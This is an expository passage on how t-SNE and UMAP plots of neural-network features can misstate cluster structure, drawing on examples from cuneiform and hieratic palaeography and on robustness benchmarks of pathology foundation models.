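Neighbours in the plot usually belong to the same group. When van der Maaten and Hinton gave each handwritten digit the label of its nearest neighbour, they got 5.75 per cent wrong using the pixels and 5.13 per cent using the positions in the plot. But the nearest point in the plot is often not the image with the most similar features. On synthetic data, Kobak and Berens found that a standard t-SNE plot kept on average only 13 per cent of each point's ten nearest neighbours. This was a hard test, since the points within each group were random noise in 50 dimensions. Still, a palaeographer looking for the example most like a given one should compare the features, not the positions in the plot.

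Distances between clusters are a different matter. Kobak and Berens rewrite the loss as a constant plus two terms:

−Σ pᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + log Σ wᵢⱼ

The first term pulls pairs together in proportion to their affinity in the features, while the second pushes every pair apart regardless of features. For images in different clusters, the affinity is practically zero. With a width of 1, an image at distance 10 contributes e⁻⁵⁰ and one at distance 20 contributes e⁻²⁰⁰, a difference too small to show in any plot. Widely used implementations set the probability to exactly zero for all but the nearest images, whose number is usually three times the perplexity. If no pair links two clusters, the loss contains no information about how far apart they should be. The clusters keep repelling each other more and more weakly, so the final gap depends partly on when the program stops.

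The imaginary matching and misordering networks put different forms next to the plain 7. Suppose each network had 200 examples of each form, tightly clustered in the same pattern around the positions given earlier. At a perplexity of 30, only the 90 images nearest to each image count, and all 90 would have the same form. Both networks would then produce the same affinities, the same loss and the same range of possible plots. Each plot would show three clean clusters, and readers couldn't use the loss to tell which network had the order right.

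Clusters that touch or overlap can be more informative, because some of their images probably have neighbours in the other cluster. This may be why Verwimp's team could correctly guess the unrecognised sign's city from the plot of ANSZE and GIRI3.

### Moving the points

No formula gives the best positions directly, so t-SNE starts from a rough layout and improves it in small steps, a procedure known as gradient descent. The gradient for image i is

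∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Each step moves the image against this gradient. If p is larger than q, the pair is too far apart and moves closer, and if p is smaller, it moves apart. The division weakens the force between points that are already distant. Van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 steps and added part of each movement to the next, which speeds up progress.

Neighbours that start on opposite sides of the plot could get stuck there, with other groups in between. To prevent this, t-SNE first multiplies all the p values by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and later implementations use 12 for the first 250. The p values then add up to 4 or 12 while the q values still add up to 1, so the algorithm treats nearly every pair of neighbours as too far apart. Groups contract into tight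 clumps with empty space around them and can slip past one another. The program then removes the factor, and the clumps spread out.

t-SNE can end in many different layouts that no small change would improve. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that the loss varied little between runs, but the loss depends little on how the clusters are arranged.

### UMAP and the starting layout

The main alternative to t-SNE is UMAP. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives the method from topology but also describes it as a way of drawing a network of neighbours. UMAP links each image only to its k nearest neighbours and subtracts the distance to the closest one from each distance, so the closest always gets a weight of 1. With k = 3 and distances of 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. UMAP does not scale the weights of all pairs to add up to 1. Its loss treats each pair separately and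 also penalises unrelated images for lying close together, which pushes them apart. To save time, the program applies this repulsion to only a few randomly chosen points at each step.

UMAP plots usually have tighter clusters than t-SNE plots, with more white space between them. de Bodt and colleagues attribute this to stronger attraction, and Kobak and Berens found that UMAP's plots roughly resemble those of t-SNE with an exaggeration factor of 4 left on to the end. UMAP's minimum distance setting also controls how densely points can pack, and McInnes and colleagues call it "essentially aesthetic". A compact cluster in a UMAP plot is therefore not evidence that a variant is uniform. In *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, Islam and Fleischer (2025) found that repulsion largely sets the distances between clusters, and UMAP chooses the points to repel at random, so a wide gap does not show that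 two variants are very different. McInnes and colleagues also advise care with fewer than 500 images, and many individual signs would fall below that number.

Since neither loss does much to fix the overall arrangement, the starting layout, or initialisation, largely decides it. t-SNE originally started from random positions close to the centre. Many programs now start from the first two principal components, while UMAP by default starts from a layout calculated from the network of neighbours. Kobak and Linderman demonstrated the effect in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), using 7,000 points sampled from a circle. From a random start, t-SNE drew a knot and UMAP a torn tangle. From an informed start, both drew the circle. They then reran an earlier comparison that had credited UMAP with preserving overall structure better, and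 measured the correlation between distances in the plot and distances in the data for three sets of cell measurements:

| Method | Start | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | Random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| t-SNE | PCA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| UMAP | Random | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| UMAP | Network of neighbours | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

The starting layout affected the correlation more than the choice of method did, but even the best correlation was only 0.70. For the 7s, a random start would arrange the three clusters by chance, whereas a PCA start would begin with the right pair side by side. Rare variants may not benefit from a PCA start, because, as Kobak and Berens point out, a small group contributes little to the total variation. The first two principal components may therefore not separate it from the rest, and a high perplexity then pulls it towards unrelated clusters.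 In one of their plots of mouse retina cells, this left the light-sensitive rods and cones in the middle of cells of a quite different type.

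## When does the plot misstate what is in the features?

t-SNE provably draws separate clusters when the features contain sufficiently distinct ones. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that each well-separated cluster contracts during early exaggeration, the opening phase of t-SNE, but left open whether two clusters could contract onto the same spot. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) ruled that out by tracking the centre of each cluster.

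Their theorem has three conditions, whose strictness depends on a number γ. Every cluster must have at least a tenth as many images as the average cluster. Squared distances within a cluster must be similar, meaning that for some value r, none is smaller than r / (1 + γ) and every image has at least 51 per cent of its cluster within a squared distance of r. Squared distances between two clusters must be at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of their two r values, where n is the total number of images. If the features meet these conditions, t-SNE will very probably produce a plot in which any two images of a cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any image outside it.

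With 1,000 images and γ = 1, squared distances between clusters must be about 7.9 times r. With γ = 0.01, 1.07 times r is enough, but the distances within each cluster must be almost identical. Images from different clusters may then be only about 3 per cent farther apart than images from the same cluster, yet the plot places them at least twice as far apart. The theorem applies only when n is large enough, so these figures illustrate its conditions but don't guarantee how a particular plot will look.

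The proofs also concern a version of t-SNE that few people run. Li and Mossel (2026) point out in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that the exaggeration factor in the proofs grows in proportion to the number of images, whereas software normally uses 12. The proofs cover t-SNE only up to the end of early exaggeration, before the program spreads the clumps out again.

More importantly, these theorems support inferences from the features to the plot. A reader of the plot needs to infer clusters in the features from clusters in the plot, and the theorems don't justify that, because quite different features may produce the same plot.

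### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

The silhouette score measures how distinct a set of groups is. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group, and b its average distance to the images in the closest other group. The image's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of the whole set is the average over all images. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. It is 0 when images are as close to another group as to their own, and negative when they are closer to the other group.

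Suppose two groups of signs have squared distances of 1 within each group and 4 between them. Now add 100 to every squared distance:

| Features | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | √1 = 1 | √4 = 2 | 0.5 |
| With 100 added | √101 ≈ 10.05 | √104 ≈ 10.20 | 0.015 |

The groups have all but disappeared, but t-SNE treats both sets of features identically. Its neighbour probabilities depend on exponentials of the squared distances, and

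exp(−(d² + 100) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × exp(−100 / 2σ²)

The last factor is the same for all the neighbours of an image, so it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same, and so do the perplexity, the loss and the range of possible plots. The proof by Bergam and colleagues uses the fact that a large enough constant brings any positive silhouette score as close to 0 as you like.

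Suppose every sign has a peculiarity that no other sign shares, such as its own pattern of cracks, and the network registers each peculiarity in a separate feature. If each sign scores √50 on its own feature and 0 on the other signs' features, this adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between any two signs. Independent noise spread over thousands of features has nearly the same effect in real networks, which don't keep a feature for every crack. The plot ignores this added distance, which can be an advantage, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, because it brings out a pattern that the noise would otherwise hide. But if the 100 comes from real differences in handwriting, the plot conceals that two examples of one form differ almost as much as examples of two different forms.

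Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves each sign's neighbours in the same order, from nearest to farthest. Clusters in a plot can therefore be good evidence that signs mostly have their closest neighbours within their own group, but they do not show how much closer those neighbours are. A palaeographer might conclude that the network tends to group signs with two upright wedges, but not that it separates them sharply from other signs.

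Bergam and colleagues also tried this on measurements of 2,638 blood cells. They built an impostor dataset with the same order of neighbours but much weaker clusters, and its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original plot. In the UMAP plot, the clusters were in different places but still visible. Many researchers reduce the data with PCA first, and the added constant then no longer cancels out exactly in t-SNE. But in a test on 1,000 artificial points, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

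### Nearly equal distances, inserted points and outliers

When images have many features, the distances between them are often nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues proved that if t-SNE can settle on a layout for some dataset, it can also settle on that layout for data whose distances are as close to equal as you like. They demonstrated this with 200 points whose squared distances deviated from equality by at most 1 per cent, and obtained strikingly different plots by choosing the deviations carefully. The deviations were really in the data, but t-SNE magnified them enormously. A researcher with real images wouldn't know whether deviations that small came from the strokes or from something trivial.

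Li and Mossel proved that if all distances between images in the features are exactly equal, the best layout puts every image on the same spot. The affinities in the features are then all equal, and the plot can match them only if its own distances are all equal too. In a plane, more than three points can be equally far apart only if they coincide. *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy* (2026) describes this as a failure driven by symmetry.

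The same collapse occurs with any features if the perplexity is at least n − 1, because t-SNE then treats all the other images as equally good neighbours of each image. This could matter for rare signs. If a plot contains only 20 examples of one sign and uses a perplexity of 30, the ideal layout is a single point, and any pattern in the actual plot comes from the software.

Li and Mossel also considered points scattered at random over a sphere with very many dimensions. If all the Gaussian curves have the same fixed width, the layout with the lowest loss crowds nearly all the points into a tiny area. If a thin band is cut out of the sphere at the equator, t-SNE should separate the two remaining caps according to Arora and colleagues' earlier theorem, yet Li and Mossel's result still applies. Both can be true if the caps separate on a very small scale while most points within each cap lie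 beside points they were not close to on the sphere. Li and Mossel's simulations mainly supported this explanation. Their theorem concerns ever larger numbers of points and dimensions, so it doesn't predict how t-SNE will arrange 200 cuneiform signs. It does suggest that running the program for longer, or finding a lower loss, will not necessarily improve the plot.

One badly placed image can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated cleanly. When they added one point at the average of the rest, the two clusters disappeared from the plot. With so many dimensions, two random points are about 1.4 times as far from each other as they are from the average, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and pulled them all towards it. A PCA plot hardly changed. In a collection of 2,225 news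 articles, adding 220 such points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues chose the positions to do as much damage as possible, and ordinary data may rarely contain such points.

t-SNE can also make outliers, images far from all the others, look ordinary. Because an outlier's own probabilities still add up to 1, t-SNE must draw it close to something. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the remaining points by the largest distance among those points. They proved that in a large t-SNE plot this ratio cannot be much above 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the features. In practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a set of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters, while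 t-SNE put them at the edges. In a t-SNE plot, a sign form that survives in only one example could therefore look like a slightly unusual member of a common form.

### Gradual change drawn as separate clusters

Scribal forms often shade into one another, as some examples of SZU and some of the Maya glyphs do. A t-SNE plot can make these gradual transitions look like sharp divisions.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, kept a finished t-SNE plot of two overlapping groups fixed and calculated where t-SNE would put one additional point. As they moved this point in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other, its position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other between 47 and 48 per cent of the way across. The plot therefore places points from the overlap in one cluster or the other without showing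 that they could almost as easily have been placed in the opposite one. Liu and colleagues call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity.

The method assumes that adding one point would barely move the others. In tests with 1,000 to 5,000 points, removing a point changed the layout by only about 3 to 7 per cent. There are exceptions, such as the point that Bergam and colleagues placed at the average.

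Liu and colleagues found the same problem in the features of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Images that the network classified with low confidence appeared in well-separated clusters in the t-SNE plot. They then gave the network images of textures, which belong to none of its ten classes. t-SNE placed some of them in the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles, although their features seemed to show mixed class membership. A compact cluster in a t-SNE plot may therefore contain images that do not belong there.

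Liu and colleagues looked for such images by slightly changing each image's features and recording how far its point moved in the plot. They tested how well this perturbation score separated the misplaced textures from the real members of three clusters. The result averaged 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The score can therefore help flag images that may be misplaced, but it isn't accurate enough to remove them automatically.

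Other data show similar effects. De Bodt and colleagues used t-SNE and UMAP to plot the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations, and they warn that in such plots a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. When they plotted 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, both methods emphasised separate clusters, and t-SNE in particular hid the continuous course of development. Liu and colleagues ran t-SNE on points from a rolled-up sheet with no gaps, and the plot split the sheet in two. Two clusters of one sign could likewise be the ends of a continuous range of handwriting.

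Liu and colleagues found that a low perplexity can cause a different kind of false cluster, by breaking even a uniform group into many small pieces in arbitrary places. They measure this with a singularity score, which is high where a tiny change in the features would move a point a long way in the plot. As perplexity rises, the highest scores fall steeply and then level off, and they recommend a perplexity near where the levelling off begins. For a set of 421 mouse cells, this gave a perplexity of 25, while another published method chose 3. The plot at 25 had fewer spurious groups, and its distances between neighbours matched those in the data better (0.56 compared with 0.50). No setting is safe for every purpose, though, because raising perplexity much further can merge real groups.

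### Why repeating the plot is not enough

One check is to run the program again and see whether the same clusters appear. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) made up to 1,000 plots of each of 31 datasets. They used UMAP at its default settings, so their numerical results do not carry over directly to t-SNE. To compare two plots, they shifted, rotated and scaled one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measured the remaining differences.

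Stability varied greatly between datasets. In an artificial dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters changed between runs, so two analysts with identical data and settings could have counted different numbers of groups. But UMAP plots of a single round cloud of random points, with no clusters in it, showed patches of higher and lower density that were almost identical in every run. The median of 1,000 plots looked nearly the same as any one of them.

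Rerunning t-SNE changes the program's random choices but not the sample. If a few dozen points in the sample lie close together by chance, they will be close together in every run, so a cluster that appears every time may still be noise.

Nylund and colleagues recommend changing the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some points, and then taking each point's median position across the runs. Adding 1 or 5 per cent noise reduced the false patterns without making the plots much worse on standard quality measures. More noise improved some measures of the overall arrangement but damaged local detail. For cuneiform signs, leaving out whole tablets at random would be a stricter test, because signs from one tablet share a scribe and a photograph.

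### Clusters that the plot misses

t-SNE can miss groups that exist in the features, so a plot without clusters does not show that the network has merged the variants. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, collected five datasets in which the pairwise similarities clearly fell into blocks, with most close neighbours in the same group. They ran t-SNE for ten times the usual number of steps, but none of the plots showed the main groups. Three looked like a diamond made of many small fragments, one like a ball and one like a tangle of hair.

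For the three smallest datasets, Yang and colleagues tried perplexities from 10 to 150, other versions of the heavy-tailed curve, and two better ways of minimising the loss, but none of these brought out the groups. A different method, stochastic cluster embedding, showed the groups clearly, even though its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss than the t-SNE plots. The problem was therefore the loss that t-SNE minimises, rather than how well it was minimised. This means a researcher cannot use the size of the loss to judge which of two plots shows the groups better.

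Yang and colleagues also checked whether real data meet the conditions of the proofs. Linderman and Steinerberger require every pair of images within a cluster to have at least a certain affinity. In a standard set of handwritten digits, 48 per cent of such pairs fell below that level, and even the digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used as their example did not meet the condition. None of the datasets checked had the separation that Arora and colleagues require, at any value of γ. The proofs therefore cannot explain why t-SNE succeeds on these datasets, some of which are standard examples for the method.

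Long, curved groups are a particular problem for both proofs. If each sign in a chain resembles the next but the two ends look quite different, the ends have almost no affinity even though they belong to the same group. A sign whose form changed slowly over several generations of scribes might well produce such a chain in the features. Yang and colleagues' datasets have between 58,000 and 11 million points, far more than the number of examples of any one sign, so the failures on those datasets may not be typical of plots of variants. But they are enough to show that when a cluster is missing from the plot, the features need checking too.

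### Should researchers stop drawing these plots?

Most of the debate over this question has been in biology, where researchers use t-SNE and UMAP to look for cell types. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found the distortions so extensive that they called the plots counter-productive even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original measurements with its 30 nearest neighbours in the plot. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of cells in the two lists combined that appear on only one of them, was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 cells.

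The plots also distorted larger-scale relationships. When Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the correlation between the rankings in the plots and in the original data was at most 0.4. They also compared two methods of merging data from different experiments. Both mixed the cells about equally well in the full data, but in a UMAP plot the cells looked well mixed for one method and hardly mixed for the other. A plot coloured by museum could be similarly misleading about whether the collections mix.

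Some distortion is unavoidable. Chari and Pachter cite a theorem that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20 per cent would take at least 1,842 dimensions. In a deliberately provocative demonstration, they also trained a network, Picasso, to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well distances were preserved, the elephant matched or outperformed t-SNE and UMAP.

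Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced that result but objected to the measures. t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve distances, and biologists mostly want to know which cells belong together. Lause and colleagues therefore asked how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot were of the same type, and how often they were the same individual cells as in the full data:

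| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA plot and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of the same type | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Same neighbours as in the full data | Above 15%, below 40% | Below 5% |

The elephant is a much worse plot by these standards, which refutes the claim that t-SNE is equally arbitrary. The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could have favoured plots that show clusters, but a simulation with known types led to the same conclusion. For variants of a sign, the upper row is encouraging if the variants are as distinct as cell types, but the lower row is another reason to look for a sign's closest match in the features.

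The two sides also interpret one finding differently. Lause and colleagues found that cell types had a much higher silhouette score in the plots than in the full data. They took this as a sign that distances between points with thousands of measurements are not very informative, and that preserving them may be undesirable. The proof by Bergam and colleagues suggests another interpretation, that t-SNE will draw clear gaps whether the separation is strong or weak. Both can be right, since the plot may identify the correct groups and still exaggerate how distinct they are.

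The papers agree more than their titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the plots distort distances and that nobody should calculate results from them. They defend the plots only as a source of hypotheses, which researchers must then test in the full data. De Bodt and colleagues take the same position, and their review has the support of 21 specialists, including Kobak and the lead developer of UMAP. These researchers have an interest in the methods, but they are also unusually frank about the faults.

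De Bodt's team cites a 2025 paper by Jeon and colleagues, *Stop misusing t-SNE and UMAP for visual analytics*, as evidence that misuse is frequent. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey to which Jeon also contributed, examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Misinterpretation was common, especially when researchers described what they saw in a plot. Many also used plots both to confirm that their data looked as expected and to generate new hypotheses. This is risky because researchers who see what they expected in a plot are then more inclined to trust whatever else it seems to show. De Bodt and colleagues also describe a user study which found that people prefer eye-catching plots, and that clearly separated classes make a plot more eye-catching. Someone who tries several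 settings and publishes the most attractive plot will therefore tend to choose the one with the widest gaps.

### How to draw a plot that others can check

De Bodt and colleagues make twenty recommendations, many of which apply to plots of sign variants. Before making the plot, researchers should choose a measure of distance that suits the data, such as Euclidean or cosine, and decide how many principal components to keep if they shorten the features first. Keeping too few can remove the information that distinguishes a rare form before t-SNE runs.

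They should then look at more than one method and more than one perplexity. PCA is useful alongside t-SNE because any gap it shows is real. Besides starting t-SNE from PCA, Kobak and Berens recommend combining affinities calculated at several scales, so that small and large groups both have some influence. Most settings that control only the optimisation can stay at their defaults. Colouring the points by everything known about the images, including collection, date and picture quality, often reveals unsuspected problems. Odd shapes also deserve attention. De Bodt and colleagues mention stretched-out plots caused by accidentally including the sample numbers among the features.

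A plot's horizontal and vertical scales should be the same, since stretching it changes which points look close. t-SNE and UMAP plots should have no tick marks, because readers may use them to measure distances that have no meaning. Where points overlap, drawing them as small transparent dots in random order prevents a common form from covering a rare one. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* introduces a software package that displays the distortion on the plot itself.

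A published plot should come with the software version, all the settings used and the range of settings tried, and with alternative plots in a supplement. If an argument depends heavily on the plot, readers also need a measure of its quality, such as the share of nearest neighbours it preserves. The caption should include a warning that the distances between clusters may mean nothing.

Above all, de Bodt and colleagues advise against running any further analysis on the two plotted coordinates. A clustering algorithm run on a t-SNE plot will find false gaps as readily as real ones, and its output may look like independent confirmation. Researchers should instead cluster the features or a projection with more dimensions. If a plot of UD suggests that the network separates one upright wedge from two, the researcher can record that as a prediction and test it on signs that were not in the plot.

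## How can clusters come from the background, the scan or the collection?

A cluster can exist in the features and have nothing to do with how scribes wrote a sign. A network computes its features from all the pixels in an image, and these record the paper, the lighting, the scanner and the modern copyist's handwriting as well as the sign. In the cuneiform plots, the effects of handwriting and photography were hard to separate because city and museum varied together. Studies of Egyptian handwriting and of cancer tissue have examined the problem more directly.

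### Fifty-five Egyptian bees

Gerhards and Konrad (2022), in *Von Bildern und Bienen* ("Of Pictures and Bees"), set out to sort the variants of one sign in hieratic, the cursive script that Egyptian scribes wrote in ink. The sign depicts a bee and can stand for words such as "bee", "honey" and "king". They used modern copies of 55 examples dating from the Old Kingdom (third millennium BCE) to the Greco-Roman period. The copies were scans of two printed sign lists, scans of tracings that specialists had made on transparent film, and digital tracings.

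They used VIKUS Viewer, a free program for browsing collections of images. It passes each picture through MobileNet, a small network already trained on the photographs of ImageNet, and keeps 1,024 activations from the layer before the output. It then arranges the pictures with t-SNE. The network had not been trained on hieratic, so its features were those useful for distinguishing objects in photographs, such as dogs and cars.

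The first plot split the bees into two groups by source. Colouring the points showed that all the bees from printed lists were on the left and all the film and digital tracings were on the right. Each group had at first seemed to contain similar bees, but some of the bees traced on film had legs run together into a single stroke, and these were far from the printed bees drawn in the same way. Gerhards and Konrad judged the plot useless for sorting variants.

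When the researchers enlarged the pictures, they found white specks inside the ink strokes of the scans but not in the digital tracings. They concluded that the network had responded to this texture more than to the outlines. To show how strongly such properties can affect a plot, they dyed half the images red and ran the program again, which produced a plot split by colour.

The red dye shows that a difference in colour can outweigh a difference in shape, but not that specks caused the original split. Both kinds of scan had specks, yet the film tracings clustered with the digital ones. Something more specific to the printed pages, such as their rough paper, may have caused the split. A better test is to remove the suspected cause and make the plot again, which Gerhards and Konrad did next.

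They scanned printed signs at 1,200 pixels per inch, increased the contrast until nearly every pixel was black or white, and used a threshold to remove the remaining greys. They then expanded the black areas until they covered the specks, and shrank them by the same amount. Finally, they converted the outlines to smooth curves and back to pixels, so that the scans looked as much like digital tracings as possible.

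The second plot ran from detailed bees at the top to simplified ones at the bottom. From it, the researchers drew five "form classes", which are variants of the bee sign:

| Form class | Appearance | Date of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Detailed and calligraphic, with separate legs | 19th and 20th Dynasties |
| A-2 | Detailed, in the common style | Old Kingdom to 18th Dynasty |
| B | Squatter body, legs close together but not yet merged | Third Intermediate Period to Late Period |
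| C-1 | Body and legs merged, extra element between the wings | Mostly Hellenistic period or later |
| C-2 | Body and legs merged, no extra element | 26th Dynasty or later |

The network had no information about dates, so the match with chronology is good evidence that its features reflect how the sign changed. But the five groups did not come from the plot alone, because Gerhards and Konrad corrected two outliers by hand. One bee from the end of the 26th Dynasty lay near class B, and they moved it to C-2 because its legs were a single stroke. Another lay nearer to class C, and they assigned it to A-2. They describe the plot as an aid to sorting and argue that three experts working without it would produce three different sets of classes. That may be true, but these classes, like Konrad's four types of owl, do not independently confirm the plot.

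The perplexity of 30 is also large for 55 points. A form class has 11 members on average, so most of a typical bee's effective neighbours had to belong to other classes. The gradual change from detailed to simplified bees is therefore more credible than the borders between the five classes. Plots with a perplexity of 5 or 10 would help check those borders.

Cleaning can also introduce errors. The step that covered the specks fills any white gap narrower than about seven pixels, or 0.15 millimetres on the printed page. It could therefore merge legs that a copyist had drawn close together, and merged legs distinguish class C. Gerhards and Konrad also coloured the second plot by date but did not discuss whether the sources had mixed. If one source contains mostly late bees, some of the first split could remain and look like a change over time.

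### Cancer type or medical centre?

Gerhards and Konrad caught the problem because a specialist can see that two bees look alike. With thousands of images, researchers need to measure the problem. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue, are well placed to do this because they usually know both the diagnosis for each image and the hospital it came from. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue slightly differently, and these differences show in the images.

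De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models for pathology. These are networks trained on very large collections of tissue images so that other researchers can reuse their features. The test set had 2,000 small patches of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres. Each cancer type came from at least three centres, and each centre supplied at least three types, so the effects of cancer type and centre could be told apart. Each cancer type was from a different organ, which makes the biological differences between them large.

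The team made a t-SNE plot for each model and coloured it once by cancer type and once by centre. The points generally clustered more clearly by centre than by cancer type. For one model, Phikon-v2, the clusters matched the centres almost perfectly.

To measure this in the features, de Jong and colleagues found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch by cosine similarity and calculated a robustness index:

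R = (number of neighbours of the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre)

The top and bottom of the ratio are both totals over all patches. If a patch has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, it adds 30 to the top and 40 to the bottom, and a dataset of such patches would score 0.75. A score below 1 means neighbours share a centre more often than a cancer type.

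Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and most of the other models also scored below 1. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. But a score near 1 is hard to interpret, because features that reflected neither cancer type nor centre would also score about 1. Two patches picked at random from this dataset are as likely to share a type as to share a centre, with a chance of about 21 per cent for each.

The team therefore also trained simple classifiers to predict each property from the features. Logistic regression, which uses weighted sums of the features, predicted the centre from Phikon-v2 with 99.3 per cent accuracy and the cancer type with 83 per cent. Even for Virchow2, the best model on the index, it predicted the centre more accurately than the cancer type, at 95.7 against 78.6 per cent.

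The centre a patch came from also affected how it was misclassified. De Jong and colleagues classified patches by their nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that led to wrong answers. They limited this test to breast and colon cancer, which all five centres had supplied, so by chance about a fifth of these misleading neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95 per cent of the closest misleading neighbours came from that centre.

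If a network records every visible difference, later steps must ignore the irrelevant ones, and De Jong and colleagues doubt that this is possible without bias. Patients differ between medical centres, so the features that carry information about the centre probably carry some biological information too. Palaeographers have the same difficulty, because scribes in different cities wrote differently.

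### Later versions of the index

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, June 2026) extended the test to 20 models. Its benchmark, PathoROB, has four datasets, which cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the team work. All the models had the problem, and a classifier could identify the hospital from their features with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy, depending on the model. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

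The t-SNE plots still differed between models. On Camelyon, a dataset for detecting tumours, Phikon-v2's points divided first by hospital, while Virchow2's divided first into tumour and normal tissue, then by hospital within each. Models trained on more varied images generally did better, as did models trained on images together with text. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data.

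PathoROB uses a new version of the index, which ignores neighbours that match a patch in both respects or in neither:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours of the same biological class from another centre, and OS is the number of neighbours of another class from the same centre. Suppose that, of the 50 neighbours in the earlier example, 25 match in both respects, 5 only in cancer type, 15 only in centre and 5 in neither. The old index is 30/40, or 0.75, and the new one is 5/20, or 0.25. The new index ranges from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.5 means that SO and OS are equal. It separates models more sharply because it leaves out the 25 neighbours that match in both respects, which brought the old ratio closer to 1.

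Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, criticise this version on three grounds. It counts neighbours regardless of how close they are. It gives one score for a whole dataset, so it can't identify the images that cause trouble. It also silently leaves out any image whose neighbourhood contains neither kind of informative neighbour. On Camelyon, only 10 to 46 per cent of images contributed to the score, and the share differed between models.

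Their alternative scores each image separately. It finds the five nearest images of the same class from other centres and the five nearest of other classes from the same centre, then compares the average distances. The score is a margin between −1 and 1, and is positive if the images of the same class are closer. Every image gets a score because the search continues until it finds five of each.

| Measure | Phikon-v2 | Virchow2 | Balance point |
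|---|---|---|---|
| Original index, five cancer types | 0.74 | 1.2 | 1 |
| New index, Camelyon | 0.019 | 0.806 | 0.5 |
| Median margin, Camelyon | −0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Images with a margin of zero or less, Camelyon | 93.2% | 12.9% | – |

The new margin ranked the 20 models much as the index had (correlation 0.95), so the criticisms matter less for choosing a model than for finding its weak spots. Every model, including Virchow2, had a group of images that lay closer to the wrong class from their own centre. A palaeographer could use the same calculation to list the signs whose position probably depends more on their museum than on their form.

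Grisi and colleagues also tested DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary images instead of tissue. It scored 0.561 on the new index, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models. Training on tissue therefore does not necessarily remove a laboratory's signature, and may even strengthen it.

A network's features can also carry a centre's signature without placing images from that centre closest together. Grisi and colleagues predicted the centre with 95.4 per cent accuracy from the features of CONCH, another pathology model, yet CONCH scored 0.662 on the robustness index. UNI's features allowed 99.9 per cent accuracy, and UNI scored only 0.108. Across the 20 models, those whose features made the centre easier to predict were almost always less robust. But when prediction is nearly perfect for every model, a difference of a few points in accuracy can correspond to a very different arrangement of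 the features.

*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo, 2025) proposed a measure of how strongly slides separate by hospital, which needs no diagnoses. The researchers made t-SNE plots of 621 slides from two Spanish hospitals that used different scanners, then calculated the silhouette score with the hospitals as the groups. Scores ranged from 0.028 for KEEP, which had the weakest separation, to 0.686 for PLIP, which had the strongest. Across eight models, the scores had an absolute correlation of 0.890 with the original robustness index.

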